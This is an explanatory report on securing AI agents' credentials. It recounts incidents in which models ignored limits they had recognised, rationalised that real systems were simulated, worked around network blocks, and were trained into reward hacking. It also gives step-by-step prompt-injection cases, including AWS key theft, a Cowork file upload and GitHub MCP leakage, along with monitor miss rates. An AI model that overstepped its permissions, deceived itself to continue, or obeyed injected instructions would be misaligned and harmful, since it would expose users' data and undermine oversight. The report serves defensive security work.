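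The researchers also added stronger signs that the target was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of trials in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, so doubt alone was not enough to stop it. It stopped using that route only when told plainly that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated registry in 22% of trials. A false belief that the target was simulated may have removed the last obstacle to publishing.

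In September, Anthropic withdrew the stronger claims it had made in July, writing that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude said. It now describes two faults: biased reasoning, in which Claude interprets evidence in favour of continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

### Persistence at an impossible task

A model that can neither finish a task legitimately nor quit will keep trying other approaches, which may include using a credential it finds. The intended route was blocked in at least two of Anthropic's incidents. When researchers gave the internal research model a command for ending a broken task, in every trial it used the command within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit.

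OpenAI's data support the same conclusion. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI. Agents also joined the board more often when they had more room to reason. This is a correlation, and agents run for longer on hard tasks, but the concentration in unsolved tasks is hard to explain otherwise.

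Anthropic found that reminders about the scope of a task became less effective within a single run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of trials when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A warning at the start of a session that lasts for hours may therefore have little effect by the time the agent finds a credential.

Training can strengthen this behavior. In one OpenAI training run, agents received reward for solutions that relied on probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and such probing became more common. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tasks for reward. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, which required a leaked token, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's production models did. This experiment is stronger evidence than the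 message board figures because the researchers changed the training themselves.

Anthropic had also prepared training tasks with a legitimate obstacle, in which the model earned reward only for accepting failure. The company didn't use them to train the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake.

### Disregard of a known limit

Persistence explains why an agent keeps looking, but not why it does something it has recognised as wrong. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on real systems and "NOT okay". It then argued that the registry was probably simulated, and it continued.

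The model's answers to later questions were inconsistent. It admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when the researchers described the answer as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When it had admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity sometimes picked up signs that it registered the systems as real while it was describing them as simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations.

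One of OpenAI's agents provides a clearer example. After network controls blocked it from reaching the internet, it found a way around them. It could hardly have mistaken the block for permission, although it may have treated it as another part of a hacking exercise.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access for the test, so misconfiguration cannot explain this case.

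The behaviour also occurs in milder forms. A classifier flagged about 2% to 3% of training episodes for several Claude models as cases where the model recognised a constraint and then reasoned that it could ignore it. In one episode, Mythos 5 had access to a colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card without clear permission could be financial misuse, then used it on the grounds that the environment was a sandbox.

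### Clearer rules and outside checks

If an agent misunderstands its permissions, clearer instructions should help. 杨 reports that a prompt used in Siren reduced reaching outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. The prompt described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report when it lacked permission. Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on actions reduced use without good grounds to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and zero for the five other models. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software of its public products reduced its model's tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold.

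Instructions only work if the model follows them, so Anthropic also tested whether checks outside the model would have caught its incidents. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise.

A different monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% when the researchers removed the model's written reasoning. The monitor had also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A check on credential use should therefore rely on what the agent does and what its token permits, not on the agent's justification.

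## Keeping the token out of the agent's reach

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic phished a colleague as part of an internal security exercise. The email looked like an ordinary request for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step told Claude to read the user's AWS credentials file, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude sent the keys out in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

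The keys were in an ordinary file in the user's home directory, and a real attacker could have used them to do anything in the cloud account that the keys allowed.

Defences in the model and classifiers that monitor it mostly check whether the agent is doing what the user wants. In this case the user had pasted the instruction, so the theft looked like part of the task. Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would also have followed it.

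A careful contractor might have asked why the setup involved sending cloud keys to a stranger. A classifier could also block the action itself, whoever requested it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode already blocks some actions as exfiltration because the user may consider the contents confidential. But developers sometimes have good reasons to copy keys to another machine, and a classifier can't determine who controls that machine from its address.

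Limits on the agent's environment would have worked without such judgement. If Claude's commands could not have read the key file, it could not have sent the keys. Even after Claude had read them, the request to the attacker's server would have been blocked by egress control, which is enforced outside the model and restricts where the agent's environment can send data.

Claude Code's own sandbox blocks network access by default but lets commands read files outside the project folder. In this sandbox, the request to the attacker would have failed unless somebody had allowed it, but the keys could still have entered Claude's context and so reached Anthropic, the model's provider.

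After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt on Slack. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, so a prompt meant for one employee could now reach those agents directly. The team added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Files that left through an approved domain

Egress control is usually a list of approved domains and a proxy that blocks all others. In the Copilot attack, the tokens left through GitHub, which was on the list. Anthropic had a similar failure in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work.

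Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can open only the folder the user has chosen. The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine, which has a separate token with reduced permissions for each session. Someone outside Anthropic reported a way to get files out without stealing any of these tokens:

1. The attacker gets a malicious file into the user's folder. It contains hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
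2. Claude reads the file, follows the instructions and opens other files in the folder.
3. Claude uploads those files to Anthropic's file storage service, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy checks the destination, which is Anthropic's API. Cowork can't work without that API, so the proxy lets the upload through.
5. The files arrive in the attacker's account.

The attacker could have obtained anything in the folder, including any keys the user kept there. The credentials in the keychain were not at risk.

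Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that reads each request to Anthropic's API and passes only those carrying the machine's own session token, so a request with the attacker's key now fails. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data themselves. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because a Cowork request looks like any other customer's request once it reaches Anthropic's servers.

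Anthropic now treats an approved domain as permission to use every function on it, so the riskiest domains to approve are those where anyone can open an account. In Managed Agents, a service described below, the setting that lets an agent install software packages also lets it reach GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*. An attacker who supplied a token for their own GitHub account might be able to receive files there, unless the proxy also checked whose account the request used.

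### How Managed Agents separates tokens from code

Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents for other companies. Its first design put the agent's software, the code Claude wrote and the credentials in one container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a prompt injection therefore only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker who obtained the tokens there could start new, unrestricted sessions. Narrowing the scope of each token would have meant assuming that Claude could do little with it. Anthropic did not want to rely on that assumption, so it moved the tokens out of the sandbox.

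In the current design, the software around the model runs outside the sandbox and treats the sandbox as one more tool. Suppose a company offers an agent that summarises a customer's Slack channels through an MCP server:

1. The company stores the customer's Slack token in a vault. Anthropic's API accepts the token but never returns it.
2. The company starts a session and names the vault that the session may use.
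3. Claude requests a Slack tool call. The request contains no Slack token.
4. The request goes to a proxy, together with a token that identifies the session.
5. The proxy finds the Slack token in the vault by matching the server's address, adds it to the request and contacts the server.
6. The server's reply enters Claude's context.

The Slack token never enters the context, the sandbox or the software that calls the model. If the company has also stored a refresh token, Anthropic renews the access token when it expires. The company can replace or delete a token while a session is running, and the change takes effect without a restart.

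The vault protects only the keys the company puts in it. A key in the agent's instructions or in an uploaded file is as exposed as it would be without the vault. *Managed Agents*, a third-party copy of what appears to be Anthropic's reference for developers, warns against putting keys in prompts because the keys remain in the session's history.

### Placeholders for ordinary programs

Many command-line programs don't use MCP and expect an API key in the process environment. For these, Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a placeholder, a meaningless string that the sandbox holds instead of the key. The program puts the placeholder in its request, and a proxy replaces it with the real key after the request leaves the sandbox. The company can limit this replacement to requests for hosts it lists. If an injected instruction makes Claude print the environment, as in several of the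 GitHub attacks, the attacker gets only the placeholder.

Google offers a similar arrangement. Schmid (2026), in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, shows how an agent on Google's Gemini API can run GitHub's command-line tool with a dummy token. A proxy replaces the dummy token with the real one before the request reaches GitHub.

One of the three weaknesses of placeholders is that the proxy changes outgoing requests but not the replies. If a program uses its key to obtain a session token, that token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises companies to exchange the key for the token themselves and store the token in the vault.

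Some programs, such as those for Amazon's cloud, use the key to calculate a signature for each request rather than sending the key itself. A signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid, so placeholders don't work for the kind of key that Claude sent out in the February exercise. A developer in a hurry may put the real key in the sandbox instead.

The other weakness is that, by default, the proxy replaces the placeholder in the body of a request as well as in its headers. The body often contains text that the agent has written. A hijacked agent could include the placeholder in a note or comment sent to an approved service, and the proxy would insert the real key. Anyone able to read the note or comment could then copy the key. The company can prevent this by limiting the replacement to headers, where most services expect the key.

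### Whether the sandbox can read the Git token

Coding agents also need a token to download a repository and upload changes. According to Anthropic's engineering post, the service uses the repository's token to copy the files into the sandbox and "wire it into the local git remote". A remote is the saved address that git uses to fetch and upload changes. Developers sometimes include a token in this address, and git then stores the token in a settings file that any program in the sandbox could open. If the service stores the token this way, Claude would not have to handle it, but a hijacked Claude could still print it.

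The post doesn't say that it works this way, so reviewers had to interpret it. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, hi120ki repeats Anthropic's account of the remote but concludes that code in the sandbox cannot access any credential.

Later documentation supports that conclusion. The copied developer reference, *Managed Agents*, says that Anthropic never puts the token in the container. Git requests go through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after the request has left the sandbox. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (June 2026) also says that a proxy fetches GitHub repository tokens from a separate vault. It recommends the original of *Managed Agents* as up to date.

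Anthropic uses the same approach in a related product, Claude Code's cloud sessions. Anthropic says GitHub credentials never enter a session's virtual machine. According to its *Configure cloud environments*, git uses a substitute credential with limited scope, which the proxy exchanges for the real token. The phrase "wired into the remote" in the engineering post may therefore refer to a substitute credential or to the proxy's address.

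According to the documentation, code in the sandbox can't read the real Git token. However, Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, the current page on the subject, doesn't confirm this. It says only that API responses don't repeat the token and that the token can be replaced during a session. A company can check by attaching a repository with a disposable token and searching the sandbox for it.

### What an outside test found

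In April 2026 the security company Pluto Security started a Managed Agents session that was supposed to reach only GitHub's API. It had the agent run commands to find out what the sandbox contained and whether anything could leave the sandbox by another route.

Pluto Security could not bypass the egress control. Programs in the sandbox normally send their requests to the proxy because of settings in the process environment, so Pluto Security removed those settings. The sandbox then couldn't look up the address of any website, and a firewall dropped direct connections to known addresses. The proxy was the only way out, and it refused connections to hosts that were not on its allowlist.

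The agent could reach one token, which the sandbox uses to identify itself to the proxy. It was in the process environment and valid for four hours. Stealing it would have been of little use, because the proxy rejected it when Pluto Security tried it from another container. But any program could read the token's contents, which included the full list of approved hosts, so a hijacked agent could learn where it was able to send data.

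Anthropic had also added six hosts to the list Pluto Security had set. They were for Anthropic's own operations and included its API and the error-reporting service Sentry. The additions did not appear in the settings that Anthropic's API returned to the customer. A customer assessing the risk needs to know about them because Anthropic's API was the destination that let files out of Cowork.

The proxy must decrypt requests to check their contents, so Anthropic can read all traffic that leaves the sandbox, including any key that a customer has put in the sandbox instead of the vault.

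Pluto Security found that the default settings were much weaker than the design. A new agent could use all eight built-in tools without approval and contact almost any website. According to Anthropic's setup guide, shell commands still run without approval by default. The guide recommends a list of approved hosts over unrestricted access and warns that "model behavior is not a security control".

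Customers can also run the sandbox on their own machines, where Anthropic's *Security model* makes them responsible for egress control. Anthropic's proxy does not replace placeholders there, so customers have to build a proxy that does.

### Two experiments on a company's own vault

Kenney and colleagues tested the vault that their company, Corvic AI, sells. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments in the product's sandbox. In each, the sandboxed code could use one connector, a record that contains a service's address, its secret and instructions for attaching the secret to a request. The code received the connector's name but not the secret.

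One connector was for FRED, an economic data service, and the other was for GitHub. The researchers ran 16 probes and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand. The main probes were:

| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask GitHub which user is signed in | GitHub accepted the request, although the code had no token |
| Search the process environment | 20 values, none that looked like a secret |
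| Look in 12 common locations for credential files | None of the files existed |
| Inspect a GitHub request before it leaves the program | No credential attached |
| Send requests to echo services, which return whatever they receive | No credential in the replies |
| Call OpenAI's API, for which the code had no connector | OpenAI reported that the login was missing |
| Ask the cloud provider for the machine's own credentials | No reply within six seconds |

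The GitHub request was the positive control. Without it, a sandbox with no network connection would have passed every test for leaks. The echo services and OpenAI's API were negative controls, which checked that the vault did not attach the GitHub token to every request. All 16 probes gave the expected security result.

The FRED connector did not work, however, because the vault was configured to put the key in a request header, while FRED requires it in the web address. FRED returned an error saying the key was missing, and nothing leaked. The researchers scored functionality and security separately, so this failure does not lower the 16 out of 16 for security.

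The FRED experiment is weaker because it had no working positive control. The run did not confirm that the vault attached the key to any request, so the key's absence at the echo services is not very informative. The evidence that the vault sends a token to the right service and nowhere else comes from the GitHub experiment, in which two echo services and one unrelated API received no token.

The researchers also report that they did not test whether a token would be sent along if a service redirected a request to another address, or whether an attacker could take over an approved service or capture an OAuth token while the vault was renewing it. The probes did not cover browser tools or MCP sessions, and they did not check how the vault encrypts secrets, separates customers or records access.

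Most importantly, the probes were a fixed set of checks, not an attack on an agent. The experiments show that ordinary code could not find the token in the usual places, but not how much harm a hijacked agent could do through the connector. Kenney and colleagues consider a standard prompt injection test on an agent with a vault the most valuable next step.

A vault also collects many credentials in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 incident in which Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for apps on its site, and advised affected users to replace them. Users had to assume that their secrets were exposed, although the incident doesn't show that the intruders took every one.

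### What a hijacked agent can still do

The vault would have made no difference in the GitHub incident in which an agent published a user's private repositories. The agent made valid requests, and a proxy would have added the token to each one.

Kenney and colleagues estimated how much a vault reduces eight threats. They rated the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two ratings, so the highest possible score is 25.

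| Threat | Without a vault | With a vault |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Token sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a token in its environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector has more permission than it needs | 20 | 15 |
| Attacker reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages reveal a token | 16 | 8 |
| Connector is set up incorrectly | 9 | 6 |

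The researchers assigned these ratings by judgement rather than measurement, so a fall from 25 to 12 does not mean that injection attacks succeed half as often. The ratings are useful mainly for comparing the threats.

Excess permission has the highest remaining score, at 15, because a vault does not change what a token allows. Injection is next at 12, since the attacker wants to change what the agent does and may not want the token. The paper says that the scores for these two threats change least, but in its own scoring injection falls by 13 points, more than four of the other threats.

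For some agents, 12 may be too low. If an agent reads email from strangers and can also send email, hiding its token barely limits what a prompt injection can achieve. An attacker has little to misuse in an agent that can only look up economic data, with or without a vault.

Misuse through a vault can also be hard to find afterwards. Anthropic notes that when a malicious tool result steers an agent into sending data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request. Isolation can hide other evidence too. Security software on company computers could not inspect Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs later but can't watch the activity live.

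### Fixed rules on what a connection may do

A proxy that adds a token to a request can first check whether to allow the request. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the host, the method (whether the request reads or changes something), the path, the amount of data and the user's rights. The agent's reasons for making the request can't affect the result, because the proxy only compares the request with fixed rules.

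Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack channels, uses a proxy to apply rules of this kind to every request that leaves the sandbox. If a request matches a rule for a credential, the proxy adds the credential. If the host is approved but no credential rule applies, the request goes out without one. The proxy blocks all other requests. An administrator can limit a credential to one host, to one part of a site or to read-only requests.

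These limits apply even if the token allows more. A token that can change every project in a company becomes read-only for the agent if the proxy forwards only read requests. This addresses the threat that Kenney and colleagues rated at 15, as long as the agent has no other way to use the token.

Claude Code's cloud sessions have similar rules for GitHub. The proxy accepts pushes only to the session's working branch, and GitHub API requests can reach only the repositories attached to the session. A hijacked agent could still push harmful code to its own branch, but it could not overwrite the main branch or open the user's other private repositories.

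A fixed rule can't distinguish safe content from harmful content. If an agent has to message customers, a rule that permits those messages also permits one containing another customer's address. Someone also has to write the rules for each service and update them when the service changes, which is easier for an agent with one narrow job than for a general assistant.

### Approval fatigue

The usual alternative is to ask the user for approval. When Claude Code launched, Claude could read files freely but needed approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved about 93% of the requests.

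Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. But users approved nearly every request, which gave them little reason to read the next one closely. Anthropic observed this approval fatigue within weeks. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted Claude more often while it was working.

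Approval also works only if the user can recognise a harmful action. The employee in the February exercise trusted the email, so asking them to approve each step might have changed nothing. Cowork's users often can't read shell commands, so Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead of relying on their approval.

An attack can even finish before the software asks whether the developer trusts a project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files take effect too early. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository whose settings contained a hook, a program that runs at a fixed point. Claude Code ran the hook at startup, before asking about trust. Anthropic then changed Claude Code to read such settings only after the developer has agreed to trust the folder.

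Each approval request is more noticeable when an agent makes fewer of them. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, approval requests fell by 84% because Claude could work inside it without asking.

### Classifiers between rules and people

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to make many of the decisions that users previously made. The classifier misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude does more than the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Pluto Security cites a miss rate of 5.7% for synthetic attempts to send data out.

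Nobody has published a comparable figure for users. The 93% counts all approvals without separating out harmful actions, so it is unclear from these numbers whether the classifier or a person makes more mistakes. The classifier's clear advantage is that fatigue doesn't affect it. If Claude runs 1,000 harmless commands, the classifier wrongly blocks about four, while a user asked to approve each one would have to read all 1,000.

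Auto mode allows tools that can't change anything, including the tool for reading files, without sending their actions to the classifier. A key can therefore enter the context unchecked, and the classifier becomes involved only when Claude tries to do something with the key. This is another reason to keep the key file out of the sandbox.

Managed Agents now also has an automatic policy, though no set of tools uses it by default. Under this policy, the server allows or denies a tool call, and if it can't decide, it pauses the session so a person can. Anthropic says the customer's software cannot override a denial.

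It would be sensible to let fixed rules handle everything that can be specified by host, method or repository, and to ask people only about the few actions that need knowledge the software doesn't have. Kenney and colleagues would require approval for payments, deletions, publication, changes to permissions, large exports, changes to live systems and expensive requests. The user can make a real decision only if the approval request shows what will happen. Users can judge "Send 4,000 customer records to this address", but they often can't judge a long shell command.

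## Tokens that are narrow, short-lived and tied to a key

A vault hides a token from the agent but does not reduce what the token permits. In the GitHub case that Ganesan lists, an agent could publish a user's private data because one token covered every repository the user could reach. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) explains that security researchers staged the attack on a demonstration account.

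The account had a public repository with a simple Pacman game and several private repositories. The researchers connected it to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, through GitHub's official MCP server. They then posted an issue with instructions for the agent in the public repository, which anyone on GitHub could have done. The attack began when the user asked Claude to look at the open issues:

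1. Claude read the malicious issue and followed its instructions.
2. It opened the private repositories, and their contents entered its context.
3. It created a pull request in the public repository that revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls. A token limited to the Pacman repository would have prevented the leak.

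Invariant Labs considers ordinary token permissions too rigid for agents. It recommends limiting each session to one repository, with a rule enforced by a product it sells. The user can pick a different repository for each session without creating a new token, but the agent can't do a task that involves two repositories.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began checking for secrets, such as API keys, in tool calls that involve public repositories. This could stop an agent from posting a token, but it would presumably not detect other private information like a salary.

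### A broader login on the same machine

A narrow token limits an agent only if the agent can't reach a broader one. Huang (2026), in *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*, describes giving OpenClaw, an agent running around the clock on a Raspberry Pi, a GitHub token for a single repository.

Huang also connected to this computer from the code editor VS Code for other programming. As a precaution, Huang had stopped the connection from sharing SSH keys. But because Huang was signed in to GitHub Copilot, VS Code offered a credential helper, a program that supplies git with logins. Any program running under Huang's account on the Raspberry Pi could use the helper.

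As a test, Huang asked the agent to download an unrelated private repository. The download failed while VS Code was disconnected. Huang later reconnected VS Code to work on something else and repeated the request, and the download succeeded. Nobody had changed the agent's token or settings in between.

Nobody attacked the agent in this test, but an injected instruction could have led it to make the same request while the editor was connected. The agent's access depended on every credential its programs could use at that moment. Huang suggests signing out of Copilot on that computer or running the agent on a separate one. Running the agent under a separate user account should also work, since the helper served programs in Huang's own account.

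### Counting repository-hours

If a developer creates a token that covers 40 repositories and lasts 90 days, someone who steals it on the first day can reach those repositories for 2,160 hours, or 86,400 repository-hours. A token that covers one repository for one hour exposes one repository-hour.

| Token | Repositories | Hours | Repository-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and long-lived | 40 | 2,160 | 86,400 |
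| Broad and short-lived | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Narrow and long-lived | 1 | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| Narrow and short-lived | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the token's lifetime matters far more than its scope if somebody finds the token in an old log, since a one-hour token will probably have expired. But a program can copy 40 repositories soon after stealing a token, as the attack on Codex's short-lived token showed. A one-hour token is then nearly as bad as a 90-day one, and only the narrower scope helps.

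Automatic renewal can cancel the benefit of a token's short lifetime. If the agent's software keeps renewing a one-hour token for 90 days, an attacker who steals the refresh token, or who can keep steering the agent, may have access for all 90 days.

Repository-hours also don't measure what the token permits in each repository. A token that can only read code is less dangerous than one that can change it. In *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, Haulos points out that an agent with permission to upload code may be able to change a workflow, which GitHub then runs with the repository's secrets and unrestricted network access. A token for one repository could therefore expose a cloud key that gives access to much more than that repository.

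A token limited to certain repositories can also allow some actions in others. Haulos develops Airut, a system for giving Claude Code tasks by email or Slack, and has Claude test Airut's defences every night. In one test, Claude used a token limited to two repositories to open an issue in a third, which was public. GitHub lets any signed-in account, including an app, open issues in public repositories. A hijacked agent could therefore publish private code in an issue, even if its token was correctly limited.

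Airut's proxy was supposed to prevent this by checking the web address of each request. But GitHub has a second interface that uses the same address for every repository, and the proxy let those requests through. Blocking that interface would have broken GitHub's command-line tool, so Haulos made the proxy read each request and reject any for a repository outside the permitted set.

### How an MCP server asks for a token

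OAuth already provides limited scopes and lifetimes, and MCP has included it since March 2025. The current rules date from 28 July 2026. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an agent's software gets a token as follows:

1. The software contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses the request, and its reply should list the scope it needs, such as permission to read files. The reply also leads the software to an authorization server.
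2. The software opens a login page in the user's browser. Its request includes the scope and the address of the MCP server where it will use the token.
3. The user approves, and the authorization server returns a code.
4. The software exchanges the code for an access token, and perhaps a refresh token. It must also present a secret it created before the login, so an attacker who intercepts only the code can't use it.
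5. The software sends the access token in a header with every request. The MCP server must check that the token is meant for it.

The check in the last step enforces an audience limit, which restricts a token to one service. Without this check, a malicious MCP server could use the tokens it receives at other services. A server also must not pass the agent's token on to a service behind it, such as a database. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to use a separate token for that.

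An agent can start with few permissions and request more later. If it has permission to read files and then needs to change one, the server refuses the request and lists the missing permission. The software then asks for a new token that combines the old permissions with the new one. This saves the user from approving the same permission repeatedly, but the procedure never removes permissions the agent no longer needs. In a session lasting several days, the token could end up with every permission the agent needed at any point.

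The rules recommend short-lived access tokens but don't require them. When software runs on the user's own machine and has no secret of its own to identify it, the authorization server must replace the refresh token each time the software uses it. If a thief and the user's software both try to use the same refresh token, the server can detect the theft.

The July revision also made it harder to confuse one authorization server with another. Software that registers with one authorization server must not use the credentials it receives there with a different one (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, expects such rules to make it less likely that one service accepts something meant for another.

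MCP has two large gaps. Authorization is optional, so a server can comply with the protocol without requiring a login. Servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate with the agent directly are also supposed to take their credentials from the process environment, where attackers found keys in several of the GitHub workflow cases.

### What MCP servers actually use

The MCP server figures Ganesan cites come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025). Skverer works at Astrix, which sells tools for managing such credentials. He collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model read each one's README file, or introductory page. About 30% did not contain a real MCP server, so the results cover roughly 3,600 servers.

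The model classified 53% of the servers as using API keys or access tokens created by hand and 8.5% as using OAuth. In another 26.4%, the README mentioned credentials but the model could not work out the type. Excluding these unclear cases, OAuth's share would be about 14%. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% took them from the process environment.

Skverer warns that the 88% figure for servers that require credentials is probably inaccurate. A README may also be out of date or omit a login method that the code supports. Still, these errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 53% and 8.5%.

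*Exposed by Design* (2026), a newer test that did not rely on documentation, examined 414 internet-reachable MCP servers and found that 380 of them (91.8%) lacked OAuth. The remaining 8.2% and Skverer's similar 8.5% describe different connections. Skverer mainly looked at how an MCP server logs in to the service behind it, while the newer test looked at how an agent logs in to the MCP server.

Most of the 414 servers required no login or accepted a fixed bearer token. In the cases the researchers reported as vulnerabilities, that token was often predictable or empty. If such a server holds an API key for another service, a stranger may be able to use the key through the server without obtaining it.

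OAuth doesn't help much if a server implements it badly. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites earlier research that found servers commonly reused a stored authorization without checking who was calling, so one person's approval could work for somebody else.

Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many MCP tools require API keys because some of the services behind them don't support OAuth. For those services, developers can only choose the available key with the narrowest permissions and replace it regularly.

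### Naming both the user and the agent

If an agent uses its user's token, the service may be unable to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe a way to name both. Suppose Ana asks an agent to fix a bug:

1. The agent's software sends the authorization server one token for Ana, called the subject, and another for the agent, called the actor.
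2. It requests permission to change code at a particular code-hosting service.
3. The authorization server checks whether the agent may act for Ana.
4. It issues a new token that names Ana as the subject and the agent as the actor.

The code host can now record that the agent made the change on Ana's behalf. It can also let the agent propose changes but allow only Ana to delete a repository. But the actor token is optional. Without it, the new token may name only Ana, in which case the code host will treat the agent as Ana.

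The new token can be much narrower than the original, and one example in the standard lasts for only a minute. But a request that lists several permissions and several services asks for every permission at every service. If an agent needs to read email and change code, a combined request for "read" and "write" at both services would also let it change email. Making a separate request for each service avoids this.

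Revoking the original token does not necessarily revoke the new one, which is another reason to give the new token a short lifetime.

When an agent passes work to a second agent, the new token can include a history of earlier actors, but a service must base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different identity protocol for agents, objects that MCP's OAuth tokens carry no such history. The first agent also can't narrow its own token before passing it on, so it has to ask the authorization server for a narrower one.

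Services don't yet agree on how to name agents. McGuinness (2026) writes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard from April, that existing standards have no consistent way to describe the actor across different kinds of token.

### Tying a token to a key

The tokens described so far may still be bearer tokens. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a key-bound alternative:

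1. The software creates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token, it signs a short message, called a proof, with the private key.
2. The authorization server issues a token tied to the public key.
3. For every later request, the software signs a new proof. It covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service checks the signature against the public key. It refuses the request if the proof is for a different address or token.

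Someone who finds a token tied to a key in a log can't use it without the private key. A malicious service that receives the token and a proof can't use them elsewhere, because the proof is valid only for the original address. Fett and colleagues consider this more practical than audience limits, which many organisations have found too cumbersome.

Malware can copy the private key if it is stored in an ordinary file, as happened with OpenClaw's device key. A security chip prevents copying, but malware may still be able to make the chip sign future-dated proofs and steal them. A service can block this attack by requiring each proof to include a recent value that the attacker could not have predicted.

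Like device-bound cookies, DPoP does not stop prompt injection, because the agent's own software would sign a valid proof for each harmful request.

WorkOS, which sells login software, reports that the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorized request and that a security standard for open banking accepts it as one of two methods for tying a token to a key. Under MCP's core rules, however, the agent's software still sends its token as a bearer token.

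### The Agent Authenticator

In November 2026, Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposed the Agent Authenticator, a way to combine these measures. It is based on four failure classes that Ganesan identified from five incidents.

| Failure class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient bearer secrets | The agent and other programs can read credentials that work from any machine | Nx malware collected tokens from developers' disks |
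| Controls inside the agent | Text that hijacks the agent can also disable its safeguards | Settings in a repository bypassed a coding agent's trust prompt |
| Excessive scope | A credential permits more than the task needs, for longer than necessary | One GitHub token covered every repository |
| Missing attribution | A service can't distinguish the agent from its user or identify who approved an action | Not listed as the cause of any of the five incidents |

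The incidents strongly support the first three classes. Missing attribution makes an attack harder to investigate, but identifying the agent would not by itself have prevented any of these attacks.

Ganesan starts from passkeys, which people use to log in without a password. A passkey is a private key that works for one website. The browser checks which website is open, so a fake site can't trick the user into logging in with the real site's key. An agent can't use an ordinary passkey because a person has to approve each login, for example with a fingerprint.

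The Agent Authenticator would be a separate program that keeps keys for the agent. Suppose a developer wants an agent to work on one repository for a week:

1. The authenticator creates a key for this agent and this code host in the computer's security chip.
2. The developer reads a plain-language list of limits, called a mandate, and signs it with their own passkey. It specifies the service, the permitted actions, the expiry date and any actions that need separate approval.
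3. When the agent wants to upload a change, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request. The software that runs the agent determines the web address from the actual connection, so a hijacked model can't substitute another.
4. The code host checks the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key with DPoP.
5. If the agent wants to publish a release, the authenticator sends a summary to the developer's phone. The developer's approval covers only that action, and nobody can reuse it for another.

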